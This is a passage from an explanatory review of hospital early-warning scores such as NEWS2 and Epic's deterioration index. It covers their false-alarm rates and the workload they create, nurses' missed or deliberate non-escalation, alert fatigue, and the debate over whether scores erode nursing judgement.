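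Leung and colleagues tested whether the EDI could identify cancer patients who would die within 48 hours of moving to intensive care. It did so poorly, with an AUROC of 0.657 just before the transfer. The index can also rise late. In 1,987 hospital stays that led to intensive care, the average EDI a day before the transfer was 41 for patients who survived those 48 hours and 43 for those who did not. Just before the transfer, the averages were 53 and 63. Stanford's threshold of 65 would have missed most of these patients a day before the transfer.

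### How many reviews NEWS2 would demand

Pankhurst and colleagues studied 100,362 admissions to the Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Birmingham between November 2018 and July 2019. Staff there already recorded NEWS2, but an older score still triggered the alerts, so the researchers could estimate the workload NEWS2 would create before it changed how staff behaved.

After exclusions, the study included 258,678 first scores of the day. Of these, 13,793 were 5 or higher, and 268 of those came within 24 hours before a death or an unplanned admission to intensive care. Only 3,824 scores were 7 or higher, and 153 of those (4%) preceded such an event. Clinicians would therefore have to see 52 patients at the lower threshold to find one who died or went to intensive care, and 25 at the higher one. With the higher threshold, they would also miss 74% of the events.

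The number of reviews depends heavily on whether staff must respond separately to every high score. Nurses recorded an average of 4.5 scores per patient per day, and a sick patient's score may stay above the threshold all day.

| Scores that count | Alerts at 5 or more, per 100 patients a day | Full-time clinicians per 100 patients | Alerts at 7 or more, per 100 patients a day | Full-time clinicians per 100 patients |
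|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of each day | 5.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Highest of each day | 12.3 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| All | 37.6 | 7.8 | 12.9 | 2.7 |

The staffing estimate assumes that each alert takes an hour of one clinician's time. That figure comes from a Dutch critical care team on a surgical ward, whose work is closer to a response to a score of 7 than to a score of 5, so the estimates for 5 may be too high. Counting only each patient's highest score of the day, which amounts to one response per patient per day, is probably the fairest of the three methods, and it still gives about 12 urgent reviews a day for every 100 patients.

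Lowering the threshold would catch more patients, but Pankhurst and colleagues calculated that each extra 10 percentage points of sensitivity would double the number of alerts. Calling for help when a single measurement scores 3, as well as at a total of 5, would have added 8,040 flagged first scores and caught 20 more events, or about 400 extra reviews for each. This is consistent with the College's decision in 2017 to downgrade the single 3.

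The researchers would not support applying the threshold of 5 to all inpatients at their hospital. More than half of the events followed a first score below 5, so clinicians have to find those patients through ward rounds and ordinary bedside assessment, and the same clinicians would be busy answering alerts. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes how some hospitals already let senior ward nurses stand down an alert, for instance if the patient has a treatment plan.

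### Why most alarms are false

Because deterioration is rare, a small error rate among the many stable patients produces more alarms than a high success rate among the few who are in danger. The Birmingham figures show this when scaled to 10,000 first scores of the day:

| | Death or intensive care within 24 hours | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 of 5 or more | 10 | 523 | 533 |
| NEWS2 below 5 | 12 | 9,455 | 9,467 |
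| Total | 22 | 9,978 | 10,000 |

NEWS2 wrongly flagged only 5.2% of the scores that preceded no event, which sounds like a good result. But 5.2% of 9,978 is 523, and only 10 true alarms stand against them. The general formula, with the base rate as the share of all scores that precede an event, is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

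With a sensitivity of 0.462, a specificity of 0.948 and a base rate of 0.0022, this comes to about 2%.

Even eCART, if it were as sensitive and specific in Birmingham as at Yale, would give 12 true alarms and 279 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 4%. For at least half of its alarms to be true, a score with NEWS2's sensitivity could raise no more than 10 false alarms among the 9,978 negatives, a specificity of 99.9%.

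The base rate also explains most of the difference in positive predictive value between Birmingham and Yale. A NEWS of 5 at Yale had a sensitivity of 51.5% and a specificity of 94.5%, very close to the Birmingham values for NEWS2, but its positive predictive value was 9.5%, five times as high. The Yale figures imply that about 1.1% of readings there came in the 24 hours before an event, against 0.22% in Birmingham. One reason is that Pankhurst and colleagues left out patients with a decision against resuscitation, who accounted for 943 of the 1,076 deaths outside intensive care, whereas the Yale researchers did not specifically exclude patients receiving palliative care. Expected deaths are easy to predict, so including them overstates how useful a score's alarms are for finding patients whom a team could treat.

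Yale's event rate was not unusual for American hospitals. In the two large cohorts of *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, 5.3% and 4.6% of patients deteriorated during their stay. Rates per stay are much higher than rates per reading because a patient who deteriorates once may have dozens of earlier readings with no event in the next 24 hours.

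Specificity can also be very low in patients whose usual readings fall outside the normal range. In *Is National Early Warning Score (NEWS) effective in older populations*, Oakes, Riley and colleagues (2025) audited 94 patients with a mean age of 84 who moved from a general hospital to a rehabilitation unit. They counted 11,871 NEWS alerts, or 126 per patient, and put specificity at 37–48%. The audit is small and its published summary does not define the outcome, but only 3% of the patients died, so most of the alerts cannot have warned of a death.

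### How the method of counting changes the result

Staff check vital signs more often in patients they are worried about. In Birmingham, patients had about nine scores in the 24 hours before an event, twice the usual number. NEWS2 had an AUROC of 0.85 when Pankhurst and colleagues pooled every score, and 0.78 when they used only each patient's first score of the day. They argue that the lower figure better reflects the score's use as a screening test, because the pooled data include many readings from patients staff were already watching. Edelson and colleagues dealt with repeated scores by drawing one at random from each admission, and repeated the draw 100 times.

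Researchers can also use only a patient's highest score of the whole stay. By this method, a NEWS of 5 at Yale caught 84% of deteriorations instead of 52%, but it flagged 32% of all admissions, and 12% of those flagged deteriorated. The method counts an alarm several days before the event as a success, although the two may be unrelated. In Minnesota, it lowered the EDI's AUROC from 0.759 to 0.685. Epic's own figures were higher when counted by stay. It reported a mean of 0.801 that way, switched to counting individual scores in late 2022, and now reports 0.710. There is therefore no simple way to convert results from one method to the other.

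The time window has a similar effect. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) tested the EDI at a threshold of 60 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

| Time allowed for the event | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.786 | 17.7% | 1.0% |
| 12 hours | 0.773 | 17.0% | 3.6% |
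| 24 hours | 0.752 | 15.4% | 8.2% |

With a longer prediction window, more alarms are followed by an event, so the positive predictive value rises eightfold, but the AUROC falls because distant events are harder to predict. A hospital that compared one product's 24-hour figures with another's 6-hour figures could easily choose the worse product.

At Vanderbilt, 52% of the outcomes were rapid response calls. If staff can see the score, a nurse may call the team because of a high EDI, and the alarm then counts as correct whether or not the patient was in danger. Edelson and colleagues suggest that this may be why the EDI appeared to outperform NEWS in an earlier Vanderbilt study. Transfers to intensive care have the same problem to a lesser degree, since a score may prompt them too. Four of the seven Yale campuses sent alerts to response-team nurses' phones, but the scores ranked similarly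 at the other three, which suggests that the alerts had little effect on the comparison.

Successful treatment distorts the figures the other way, so a score that prompts effective treatment can look less accurate than one that staff ignore. Suppose a score flags 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate without help, and misses another 100 who would. Its positive predictive value is 10% and its sensitivity 50%. If the team prevents 40 of the flagged patients from deteriorating, researchers will find 60 events among the flagged patients and 100 among the missed. The positive predictive value falls to 6% and the sensitivity to 37.5%, although the score identifies patients at risk as well as before.

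However, averted events cannot explain most of the false alarms. In Minnesota nobody saw the EDI, so it could not have prompted treatment, and 98% of its alarms at the lowest threshold were still false. In Birmingham some patients with a high NEWS2 did get help because of the older score. But even if that help had prevented another 268 events, as many as followed a flagged score, the positive predictive value would have risen only from 1.9% to 3.9%.

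Even a true alarm is not always useful, because staff may already know that the patient is getting worse. Byrd and colleagues reviewed the records of 50 patients who deteriorated and found no preventable deterioration. In most cases, staff already knew that the patient was critically ill or had rightly moved them to intensive care for closer monitoring. The sample is small, but an accurate score would have given those teams little new information. Edelson and colleagues could not say how often clinicians already knew about the deteriorations that their six scores detected.

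## How often does a trigger bring no response, and why?

Published estimates of how often a trigger brings no response range from about one in five to more than nine in ten. Researchers get the lower figures when they start with patients who came to harm, or whom a team eventually saw, and look back for a missed trigger. They get the higher figures when they start with the triggers and count the calls that followed, because most triggers are false alarms that staff can often leave unanswered without harm. With either method, it is hard to tell whether a nurse overlooked a trigger or considered it and decided not to call.

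### How researchers count missed calls

Afferent limb failure usually means that a patient met the calling criteria, nobody called the team, and a serious event such as a cardiac arrest followed. The review *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* also covers late calls, as relative failures. In nine studies reviewed in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, staff called late or not at all for 21% to 57% of patients who met the criteria. The delays ranged from 15 minutes to 24 hours.

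Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016) found afferent limb failure in 22.1% of 285 emergency team activations at a Portuguese hospital (*Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*). Somebody eventually called the team for all of these patients, so the figure excludes patients for whom nobody ever did. Welch (2021) looked instead at emergency calls, unplanned intensive care transfers and deaths at a Seattle community hospital (*Implementation of a Proactive Rapid Response Team Nurse Rounding Protocol*). She found a failure before 35.1% of these events, meaning that the patient had met the criteria in the previous 24 hours and staff took more than 20 minutes to respond.

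In several studies in the 2019 review, patients died more often after a delayed call. In one, 15% of patients with a delayed call died in hospital, compared with 8% of the others. In another, 30-day mortality was 61.8% after a delayed call and 41.9% after a prompt one. These comparisons probably overstate the harm, because they include only patients who got a call. Including patients who met the criteria but recovered without a call would lower the death rate among those who did not get a prompt response.

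Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts*, reviewed the charts of 206 patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital, where staff must respond to an abnormal reading by calling a senior ward nurse, the patient's own team or the emergency team, depending on how extreme the reading is. The patients had 3,440 triggers during their stays. Clinicians had modified 1,058 of these in writing so that no call was necessary. Staff made no call for 1,720 (72.2%) of the remaining 2,382.

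The share of triggers that brought no response fell as the danger rose, from 77.5% of triggers for the senior nurse to 40% of those for the emergency team. Staff called for every unmodified pulse above 140 but made no call for nearly two-thirds of the unmodified oxygen saturations below 90%. The 77.5% figure is probably too high, because staff may not record a quick word with the senior nurse in the notes.

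The most extreme figure comes from Denver Health Medical Center, where only 2.5% of abnormal readings led to a rapid response call. Over six months, staff recorded 4,739 readings beyond the hospital's limits and made 120 team calls. But a patient can have a dozen abnormal readings in one afternoon, and a single call would answer them all. Of the 1,225 patients with at least one abnormal reading, 114 (9%) got a call. The primary paper is *Vital sign abnormalities, rapid response, and adverse outcomes in hospitalized patients*, by Fagan and colleagues (2012), which Pierson (2013) summarises in *Threshold Vital Sign Abnormalities as Triggers for Rapid Response Activation*.

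Of the 120 patients who had a rapid response call, 20.8% later went to intensive care unexpectedly, compared with 7.3% of the 1,111 who had an abnormal reading and no call. So the nurses were calling for patients at higher risk. But the group without a call was much larger and had about 81 of these transfers, compared with about 25 after a call. Ward doctors may have arranged many of those 81 transfers themselves, in which case the patients did get help, though not from the rapid response team.

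The table also includes a figure from a Dutch hospital. *Variation in nurses' compliance with an Early Warning Score protocol* (Leenen and Mondria, 2024) checked whether the notes mentioned any contact with a doctor or the response team after a patient's first score of 3 or more.

| Source | Starting point | Share with no timely call |
|---|---|---|
| Barbosa and colleagues | 285 emergency team activations | 22.1% |
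| *Performance of the Afferent Limb* | Patients who met calling criteria, nine studies | 21–57% |
| Leenen and Mondria | 73 first scores of 3 or more | 31.5% |
| Welch | Adverse events on wards | 35.1% |
| Flabouris and colleagues | 2,382 unmodified triggers | 72.2% |
| Pierson, on Fagan and colleagues | 4,739 abnormal readings | 97.5% |

Better monitoring can raise a hospital's measured rate of afferent limb failure, because more readings reveal more triggers and staff can miss a call at each one. In a Finnish study in the 2019 review, staff recorded vital signs more often for patients on automatic monitors, yet afferent limb failure was more common among them (81% versus 53%).

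### Observations that come late, above all at night

An early-warning score cannot trigger a response if nurses do not take the readings. *Patterns in the recording of vital signs and early warning scores* (Hands, Reid and colleagues, 2013) examined 950,043 sets of vital signs from a year at the general hospital in Portsmouth, England. Nurses entered the readings on handheld devices, which calculated a score called ViEWS and displayed when the next set was due. ViEWS used the same measurements as NEWS.

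Only 12.8% of the observation sets were recorded between 11 pm and 6 am, which is 29% of the day. Recording peaked between 6 and 7 am and between 9 and 10 pm, around the end and the start of the night shift, and this pattern held every day of the week. To see whether sick patients got their repeat observations, the researchers looked for the next score after each patient's last morning score and last evening score.

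| Score | Interval the protocol required | Average gap across noon | Average gap across midnight | No set from noon to 6 pm | No set from midnight to 6 am |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 4 hours | 5.6 hours | 7.9 hours | 21.8% | 64.3% |
| 7–8 | 1 hour | 4.9 hours | 6.6 hours | 18.8% | 47.4% |
| 9 or more | 30 minutes | 4.2 hours | 5.2 hours | 13.3% | 31.2% |

Nurses watched the sickest patients more closely than others, but far less closely than the protocol required. Almost a third of those who scored 9 or more in the evening had no further set of vital signs recorded before 6 am, when they should have had about twelve. The average gaps make the problem look somewhat worse than it was, because the researchers measured only the gap that spanned noon or midnight, and longer gaps are more likely to span any given moment. Some patients were also on continuous monitors, and nurses had to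 enter those readings by hand and may not have done so. But neither point accounts for a whole night without an entry.

Hands and colleagues rule out patients' absence as an explanation, since nearly all of them are in bed at night. They suggest that nurses work in fixed observation rounds because washing, meals, sleep, ward rounds and handovers leave little room for a separate timetable for each patient. They also acknowledge that the protocol may be unachievable with the available staff, or that nurses may trust their own judgement more. They did not test any of these explanations.

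Some support comes from a focus group in the 2019 review, in which 18 Danish nurses said they took observations less often than prescribed at night and during busy periods. Hands and colleagues argue for remote continuous monitoring and automatic calls. Their hospital earned royalties from the observation software, and one of them and the wives of two others held shares in the company behind it.

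The Dutch hospital's protocol was much less demanding. Leenen and Mondria reviewed 210 patients on three wards over one month in 2021. A patient with a score of 2 or more needed a new score in each of the next three eight-hour periods. Nurses recorded all three after only 26.1% of such scores, but compliance was 56% to 70% when each period was counted separately.

Nurses on the lung ward completed the full set of readings 64% of the time, compared with about 73% on the medical and surgical wards, but they were the best at repeating the readings within a day when a score was low. Respiratory rate was the reading most often missing from incomplete sets, with staff measuring it only 23% of the time. A missing respiratory rate is particularly worrying on the lung ward.

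### Scores that the nurse does not see

Even a score that is complete and on time may not reach the person who should act on it. *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* (Ede, Jeffs and colleagues, 2019) reports 55 hours of observation on 12 wards of an English teaching trust. On one ward, a nurse did not know that her patient had a high score. On another, the coordinator kept a folder with every patient's score and a note of what staff had done about it.

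The observers also noticed that health care assistants tended to take observations in bulk rounds, while registered nurses measured only their own patients. Delegating observations adds a step between the reading and the decision. But Ede and colleagues do not say that an assistant took the readings of the patient whose nurse was unaware, and they do not count the scores lost in this way. The case for limiting delegation, as the Sherwood Forest policy does above a score of 5, therefore depends more on reasoning than on measurement.

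A wrong total has much the same effect as one that nobody sees. In a British study of 370 patients, included in the 2019 review, staff miscalculated NEWS for 18.9%, and errors became more common as the score rose. Software that adds up the points, like Portsmouth's, prevents these errors, but the nurse still has to take the readings and act on the result.

### Why a nurse who sees the score may not call

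Many nurses call the patient's own doctor first. In a survey of 351 Australian nurses, 72% said they would do so before calling the emergency team, as did 75.9% in a Canadian survey. Whether this is a failure depends on the protocol. Under NEWS2, nurses should call a ward doctor or acute team nurse for a score of 5 or 6. In hospitals where one extreme reading should bring the emergency team directly, calling the ward doctor first takes up time, and the nurse may then feel bound by the doctor's decision.

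Some nurses also worry about how the doctor will react. In an Italian survey, 62% named the covering doctor as the main barrier to calling the team, and 15.4% of the Canadian nurses feared criticism. Welch lists other barriers from earlier research, such as bad experiences with the response team and the feeling that a patient doesn't look sick enough to justify calling so many people. The surveys record what nurses say would stop them from calling, which may differ from what actually does.

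Doctors also delay calls. In one study that the 2019 review summarises, 29.2% of doctors' calls were late, compared with 17.6% of nurses' calls.

In an Australian study that both the 2019 review and Hands and colleagues cite, Shearer and colleagues asked staff why they had not called for patients who met the criteria. The most common reason, given in 51.8% of cases, was that staff believed they had the situation under control on the ward. Some were waiting for test results or another doctor's opinion. Many had recognised that the patient met the criteria and were worried, but still did not call.

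Staff may also believe that the patient is no worse than usual. Nurses told Ede and colleagues that a high score "is usual for the patient", and staff did not always call again if the readings stayed at the same abnormal level. That belief may be right for a patient with chronic lung disease. But a patient who has had a new illness for two days can also have readings that match yesterday's, and a nurse who compares them only with the previous shift's will miss the change from the patient's usual readings.

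Nearly every list of causes includes workload, mostly because staff cited it or researchers suggested it. None of the studies here compared response rates between well-staffed and short-staffed shifts, so the size of workload's effect is unknown.

Welch's hospital tried to make it easier for nurses to ask for help. Any nurse could put a patient on a watch list based on worry alone, and an experienced response nurse would visit within four hours and then once a shift. Afferent limb failure fell from 35.1% of adverse events to 20.8%. However, Welch counted a documented visit by the response nurse as a response, and the hospital had no standard way to document these visits before the project, so some of the fall may be due to better record-keeping. The death rate among patients who had an adverse event did not change significantly.

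### When help does not come, or changes nothing

A nurse who calls the rapid response team may get no response. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* reports 95 activations over seven months at a Nigerian teaching hospital. No team member came to 11 of them, the four members never all came together, and the first to arrive took 13 minutes on average. Those who missed a call said they were busy with other clinical work.

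Ede and colleagues describe a case in England, taken from a patient's notes. At 11 pm the patient's oxygen saturation fell, and the nurse called the junior doctor, who advised calling intensive care. Intensive care staff referred the nurse to the ear, nose and throat (ENT) team, who did not answer. An intensive care doctor came at the junior doctor's request. The nurse also reached the ENT consultant, who wanted the junior doctor to review the patient. The two specialties then disagreed about whether the patient needed a tracheostomy (an opening in the windpipe). The nurse had followed the protocol from the start, so a study that counted only whether the nurse called would record this case as a success.

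Patients on a ward outside their own specialty, whom staff call outliers, ran a similar risk. One coordinator rang three doctors to get one outlier reviewed. In another case, the doctors had written in the notes that a patient with low blood pressure should have fluids, but nobody had prescribed them, so the nurse had to find a doctor from a different team.

Once a team arrives, it usually takes some action. Lord, in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Process Evaluation*, examined the records of 298 calls at two Massachusetts hospitals. Of these, 131 ended in a transfer to intensive care, and 11 ended with no treatment and no plan for any. The true share of calls that ended without treatment or a plan is probably higher, because responders completed forms for only about half of the 683 calls and saw little point in completing one when they had done nothing. Some of these calls will have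 been false alarms that needed no treatment.

### Alert fatigue

Hands and colleagues describe how alert fatigue could develop on a ward. A nurse skips a repeat observation or a call, the patient comes to no obvious harm, and the nurse concludes that skipping is safe. With positive predictive values as low as those in Birmingham and Minnesota, nearly every skipped call would reinforce that belief.

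Flabouris and colleagues found a pattern consistent with alert fatigue. Staff rarely called for the most frequent triggers, such as an oxygen saturation of 90–94%, which came up 658 times and went unanswered in 87.7% of the unmodified cases. The number of triggers also had a correlation of 0.988 with the number of missed calls, but this is weak evidence for fatigue. If nurses missed a constant 70% of triggers, patients with more triggers would still have more missed calls and the correlation would be close to 1. To demonstrate fatigue, researchers would have to show that the proportion of missed calls rises with the number of alerts. Frequent triggers are also mostly mild, so a nurse may reasonably judge them less urgent.

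*Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* (Bedoya, Clement and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test of an electronic alert. A teaching hospital and a community hospital in an American health system built NEWS into their electronic record. A pop-up appeared at a score of 7, and the nurse could give a reason for not acting or cancel the alert without giving one. The researchers compared 42,402 patients from the year before the change with 42,920 from the year after.

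The software issued 175,357 alerts, which Bedoya and colleagues report that nurses "generally ignored". Only 2.2% of alerts at the teaching hospital and 7.4% at the community hospital came within 12 hours before a death or a transfer to intensive care. The rate of intensive care transfer or death did not change significantly at either site. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares the rate after the change with the rate before it, was 0.94 at the teaching hospital (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.05) and 0.90 at the community hospital (0.77 to 1.05). These data are compatible with a modest benefit or none.

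The researchers attribute the lack of effect to the alerts' poor accuracy and nurses' neglect of them. This explanation is plausible, but since nurses rarely acted on the alerts, the study cannot show what would have happened if they had. Refitting the score to the hospitals' own data improved its accuracy, but nurses might still have neglected the alerts, because even a much better score would produce mostly false alarms.

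Researchers have published more on the EDI's accuracy than on how staff handle each alert. Stanford's high threshold produces few alerts. The nurse and the doctors both record the outcome of their huddle, so the hospital can check whether staff discussed an alert. Staff who don't respond to a NEWS pop-up leave no such record.

### Ignoring an alert, or judging that it needs no action

When a nurse makes no call, the data don't show whether the nurse never saw the score or examined the patient and found nothing new. Pierson repeats the Denver researchers' inference that nurses must have used judgement because they called for so few abnormalities, but nurses who paid no attention would also have called for few. The higher rate of intensive care transfer among the patients they did call for is better evidence of judgement. Bedoya and colleagues cannot tell neglect from judgement when a nurse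 cancels an alert without giving a reason. The time a pop-up stays open helps only a little, because clinicians close most pop-ups within seconds, which is too quick to reassess anyone but long enough for a nurse who has just examined the patient.

The Adelaide charts partly separate decisions from omissions. The 1,058 modified triggers reflect clinicians' decisions to change thresholds, but the 1,720 unanswered triggers include both decisions and omissions, as Flabouris and colleagues acknowledge.

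In the Dutch data, nurses contacted a doctor or the team after the first high score for 84.8% of patients who had a complication during their stay and 55.0% of those who did not. The nurses may have judged correctly who was really ill. But the researchers identified complications from the doctors' own reports, and a doctor whom a nurse has called is more likely to find and record one.

Only researchers who ask the staff can tell directly whether staff missed a trigger or chose not to act on it. Shearer and colleagues asked after the event, when staff had good reason to present a missed call as a decision. Ede and colleagues asked on the ward during the shift. They found one nurse who did not know the score and others who knew it and thought it normal for the patient, but they did not count how often each happened. The observers also affected what staff did. One nurse, on realising that they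 were interested in early-warning scores, tapped a registrar on the shoulder to "fill him in" on a few abnormal readings, which would have counted as an escalation in the notes.

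## Do nurses and doctors defer to the score or judge for themselves?

Most nurses say they use both the score and their own judgment. They follow the score when it agrees with their impression of the patient, and many trust their impression when the two conflict. Experienced nurses worry that junior colleagues no longer form their own impression because the score seems to make it unnecessary. The evidence for this worry comes almost entirely from interviews and surveys, in which nurses are usually describing other nurses rather than themselves.

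Unlike Ede and colleagues on their English wards, Jones, Brown and colleagues (2026, *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*) counted how many missing calls were deliberate, at a hospital in Perth, Western Australia. Between April and June 2024, Jones visited the wards, looked for charts that showed a trigger but no response, and asked the nurse why. In 15 cases the nurse had called someone but forgotten to record it, in 13 the nurse had decided not to call, and in 6 the nurse had not realised that a call was due. About two-thirds of the 19 calls that nobody made were therefore deliberate omissions, but an audit of the charts alone would have counted all 34 cases as failures.

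These were mostly mild triggers. When a reading was extreme, nurses almost always called as the protocol required. The one exception was a nurse looking after a 20-year-old autistic man whose systolic pressure had fallen to 75. The nurse called a registrar instead because the man had no symptoms, his usual pressure was in the 90s, and the nurse knew that an emergency team would distress him.

The numbers are small. Jones works at the hospital, so some nurses may have said a call was unnecessary rather than admit they had missed it. Jones concludes that critical thinking underlies nurses' decisions about escalation, but did not interview the six nurses who were unaware of the trigger, who were the most likely to contradict that conclusion.

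### The fear that numbers replace looking

Langkjaer, Bove and colleagues (2021), in *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems*, held focus groups with 45 nurses from six Danish hospitals. The nurses described a "clinical gaze", in which they touch the patient's forehead, feel whether the pulse is irregular, notice pallor or sweating, and listen to the breathing. They said that no one leaves nursing school with this skill and that it takes years to develop.

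Critics argue that scoring deprives nurses of practice in judging patients for themselves. A nurse can collect a full set of readings without talking to the patient, or can leave the task to an assistant. If the total is low, the protocol requires little more, so the nurse may not notice the patient's colour or manner. Over the years, they argue, nurses on the ward become able to calculate the score but not to tell when it is wrong. *Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management* summarises a scoping review of 23 articles that reported evidence that nurses rely heavily on scores rather than on assessing the patient.

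Relying on the score is most dangerous when a seriously ill patient's vital signs stay normal. On one ward that Ede and colleagues observed, staff thought the two sickest patients were those with bleeding from the oesophagus. Neither had a triggering score, because both were stable for the moment. A nurse who went by the scores would have ranked them among the least sick.

### What a score gives a junior nurse

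The opposing claim is that a score gives inexperienced staff a standard to work to and the authority to call for help. One nurse in *Developing a sociocultural framework of compliance* said that a score of 5 "gives you the confidence" to tell a doctor to come immediately. Nurses need that confidence because, according to another nurse in the study, doctors commonly respond to calls with irritation, particularly at night. The Danish nurses described the score as a language they shared with doctors, who would understand at once if told that a patient's score had risen from 3 to 8 in six hours.

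A score gives a nurse more authority with a doctor only when it is high. A surgical nurse with a year's experience told Langkjaer and colleagues that a patient with a score of 2 doesn't sound as dangerous as one with a 6, whatever else the nurse has noticed. Before hospitals used scores, that nurse could only have described the patient, but the doctor would have had no low score to weigh against the description. This is one reason some hospitals now ask nurses to record their worry formally.

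### Junior and senior nurses in a London hospital

For *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use* (2025), Nadaf, Bench and colleagues interviewed 16 registered nurses at an acute NHS hospital in London between October 2019 and March 2020. The hospital used NEWS2 and had a critical care outreach team on duty day and night. The researchers concluded that junior nurses relied too much on the score, while senior nurses tended to manage deteriorating patients themselves.

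Junior nurses talked about the protocol as a set of rules. One feared getting into trouble for not following it, because she thought the outreach team reported back to her manager. A senior nurse described how a patient's score could rise from 0 to 2 and then 3 while staff waited for it to reach 5, the threshold in the hospital's policy. Under NEWS2, the registered nurse decides whether to act when the score is below 5, so these nurses reportedly stopped using their judgement at the scores where it was required.

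In the interviews, junior nurses discussed only vital signs, although a senior colleague said she constantly taught a wider bedside assessment that begins with the airway and breathing. The juniors usually reported a high score to a senior nurse first, whatever the protocol said. Once that nurse arrived, they felt their part was over, wrote down what they had done and went back to their other patients. Nadaf and colleagues argue that this deprives junior nurses of practice in making decisions.

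Senior nurses sometimes cancelled the outreach team before it reached the ward. One with 41 years' experience said her patient was already on the right antibiotics and oxygen, and asked what outreach could add. She may well have been right, but because most alarms are false, a nurse who turns the team away seldom finds out when her judgement is poor. Nurses who don't call the team may still treat the patient themselves. *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients*, an audit of records at several sites, found gaps in escalation but also a range of treatments that nurses had given on their own authority. It did not examine whether these treatments helped.

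The division between junior and senior nurses is less clear than the study's conclusions suggest. Nadaf and colleagues defined junior nurses by pay grade, but six of the eight nurses on the lowest grade had been registered for at least five years, and four of those six had spent most of that time abroad. Some of what the researchers call over-reliance may therefore be the caution of experienced nurses who are new to the British system or have little standing in it. The discussion of junior nurses also quotes a nurse in a senior post, who said that escalating makes a patient "someone else's problem".

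The researchers also did not observe the nurses at work or check what happened to their patients. Their warning that wrong decisions could lead to preventable deaths is reasonable, but they do not document a case.

### Has anyone measured the decline?

Flenady, Connor and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of mandated use early warning system tools*, searched for every study of how scores affect nurses' reasoning and found 11. Ten contained evidence that scores support reasoning and eight contained evidence that they suppress it, so most contained both. Experienced nurses said that scores weakened junior nurses' reasoning, but no nurse said this about their own.

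Experienced nurses' accounts of juniors' weak judgement are useful evidence, since people whose judgement has weakened may not notice it themselves. But experienced nurses would probably find juniors' judgement weak even in a hospital without scores. Novices in most skilled work begin by following rules, and Nadaf and colleagues accept that rules help new nurses to develop. Interviews conducted only once cannot show whether junior nurses are going through this normal stage or whether the score is keeping them in it.

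Only one of the 11 studies was quantitative, a survey of 74 nurses at an Irish hospital, of whom around 70% agreed that NEWS supported their decisions. Only one, at a Canadian children's hospital, compared nurses' views before and after a score was introduced. The 15 nurses researchers spoke to beforehand expected the score to improve their critical thinking. The 8 they spoke to afterwards complained that the rigid protocol made them doubt their decisions. Flenady and colleagues describe the two groups as the same nurses in their text but as different nurses in their table. The Canadian study recorded nurses' opinions and did not test their critical thinking.

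Four of the same researchers and Flenady then questioned 305 registered nurses in a larger survey (Le Lagadec, Massey and colleagues, 2024). Only 3.6% believed that warning tools did not impede the development of nurses' thinking. When the score and their judgement disagreed, 40% said they overrode the protocol, and larger shares said they left out readings or recorded them inaccurately. These nurses often did not defer to the score. Because 91% of them had more than five years' experience, the survey provides little evidence about how new nurses develop.

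The most direct comparison of behaviour suggests the opposite. In a simulation study that *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* summarises, 53% of nurses trained in MEWS measured the patient's respiratory rate, compared with 25% of untrained nurses. The trained nurses were also more likely to assess the patient immediately (77% versus 58%), although chance could explain that difference. The training seems to have prompted nurses to examine the patient, even though only 11% of those trained calculated the score correctly. However, a simulation cannot show how years of routine scoring affect nurses' behaviour.

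Any decline would also have to be measured against wards before NEWS, and the evidence about them is not encouraging. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* cites a study from Denmark before hospitals there adopted NEWS. One in five ward patients developed abnormal vital signs, and their 30-day mortality was three times as high as that of other patients. Nurses were unaware of the abnormal signs in half of the patients who had them. Some of those nurses may still have noticed that the patient looked ill, but unaided observation was clearly missing a great deal. The London nurses likewise said that fixed observation rounds and neglect of the respiratory rate predated NEWS.

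The claim that scoring erodes nursing judgement is plausible but unmeasured. Researchers could test it by following newly qualified nurses for several years, or by comparing how nurses from hospitals with and without scores assess the same simulated patients, but the published studies do neither.

### Patients with the same score

Researchers can also look for judgement in medical records, because staff who went only by the score would treat patients with similar scores alike. In *A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients*, Ede, Pickworth and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of 340 ward patients who had scored 7 or more, avoided intensive care and survived, and 50 who had scored as high, gone to intensive care and died. They hoped to learn from the comparison what had gone right for the survivors.

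The researchers found that the patients who died had received better care than those who survived. Staff had followed the escalation protocol more closely for the patients who died, and had done better on hourly observations and repeat medical reviews. These patients were older, had more existing illnesses and were earlier in their hospital stay. Since the two groups had comparable scores, the researchers infer that staff had weighed concerns the score did not capture and given more attention to the patients in greater danger.

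That reading is reasonable, but the design allows others. The researchers grouped patients by what happened after the high score. Patients who went to intensive care probably got worse before the transfer, and staff may have responded to those later readings rather than foreseen the decline. Staff may also keep fuller notes when preparing to transfer a patient. The stated comparison also leaves out patients whom staff kept on the ward and who died there, whose records would best reveal mistaken judgements.

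Of the 340 survivors, 33 still had a triggering score when they left hospital, and just over half of these had COVID-19 or a long-term heart or lung condition. Staff had probably decided that a high score was normal for some of these patients, or safe enough to go home with. The rest may have been discharged through good judgement or by oversight.

Ede and colleagues go further and conclude that only clinical staff can tell apart patients with the same score, but their data do not support "only". The review shows that the bedside score lacks useful information. A deterioration index can use some of it, such as age, existing illnesses and length of stay, because these are in the electronic record.

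### What doctors make of a reported score

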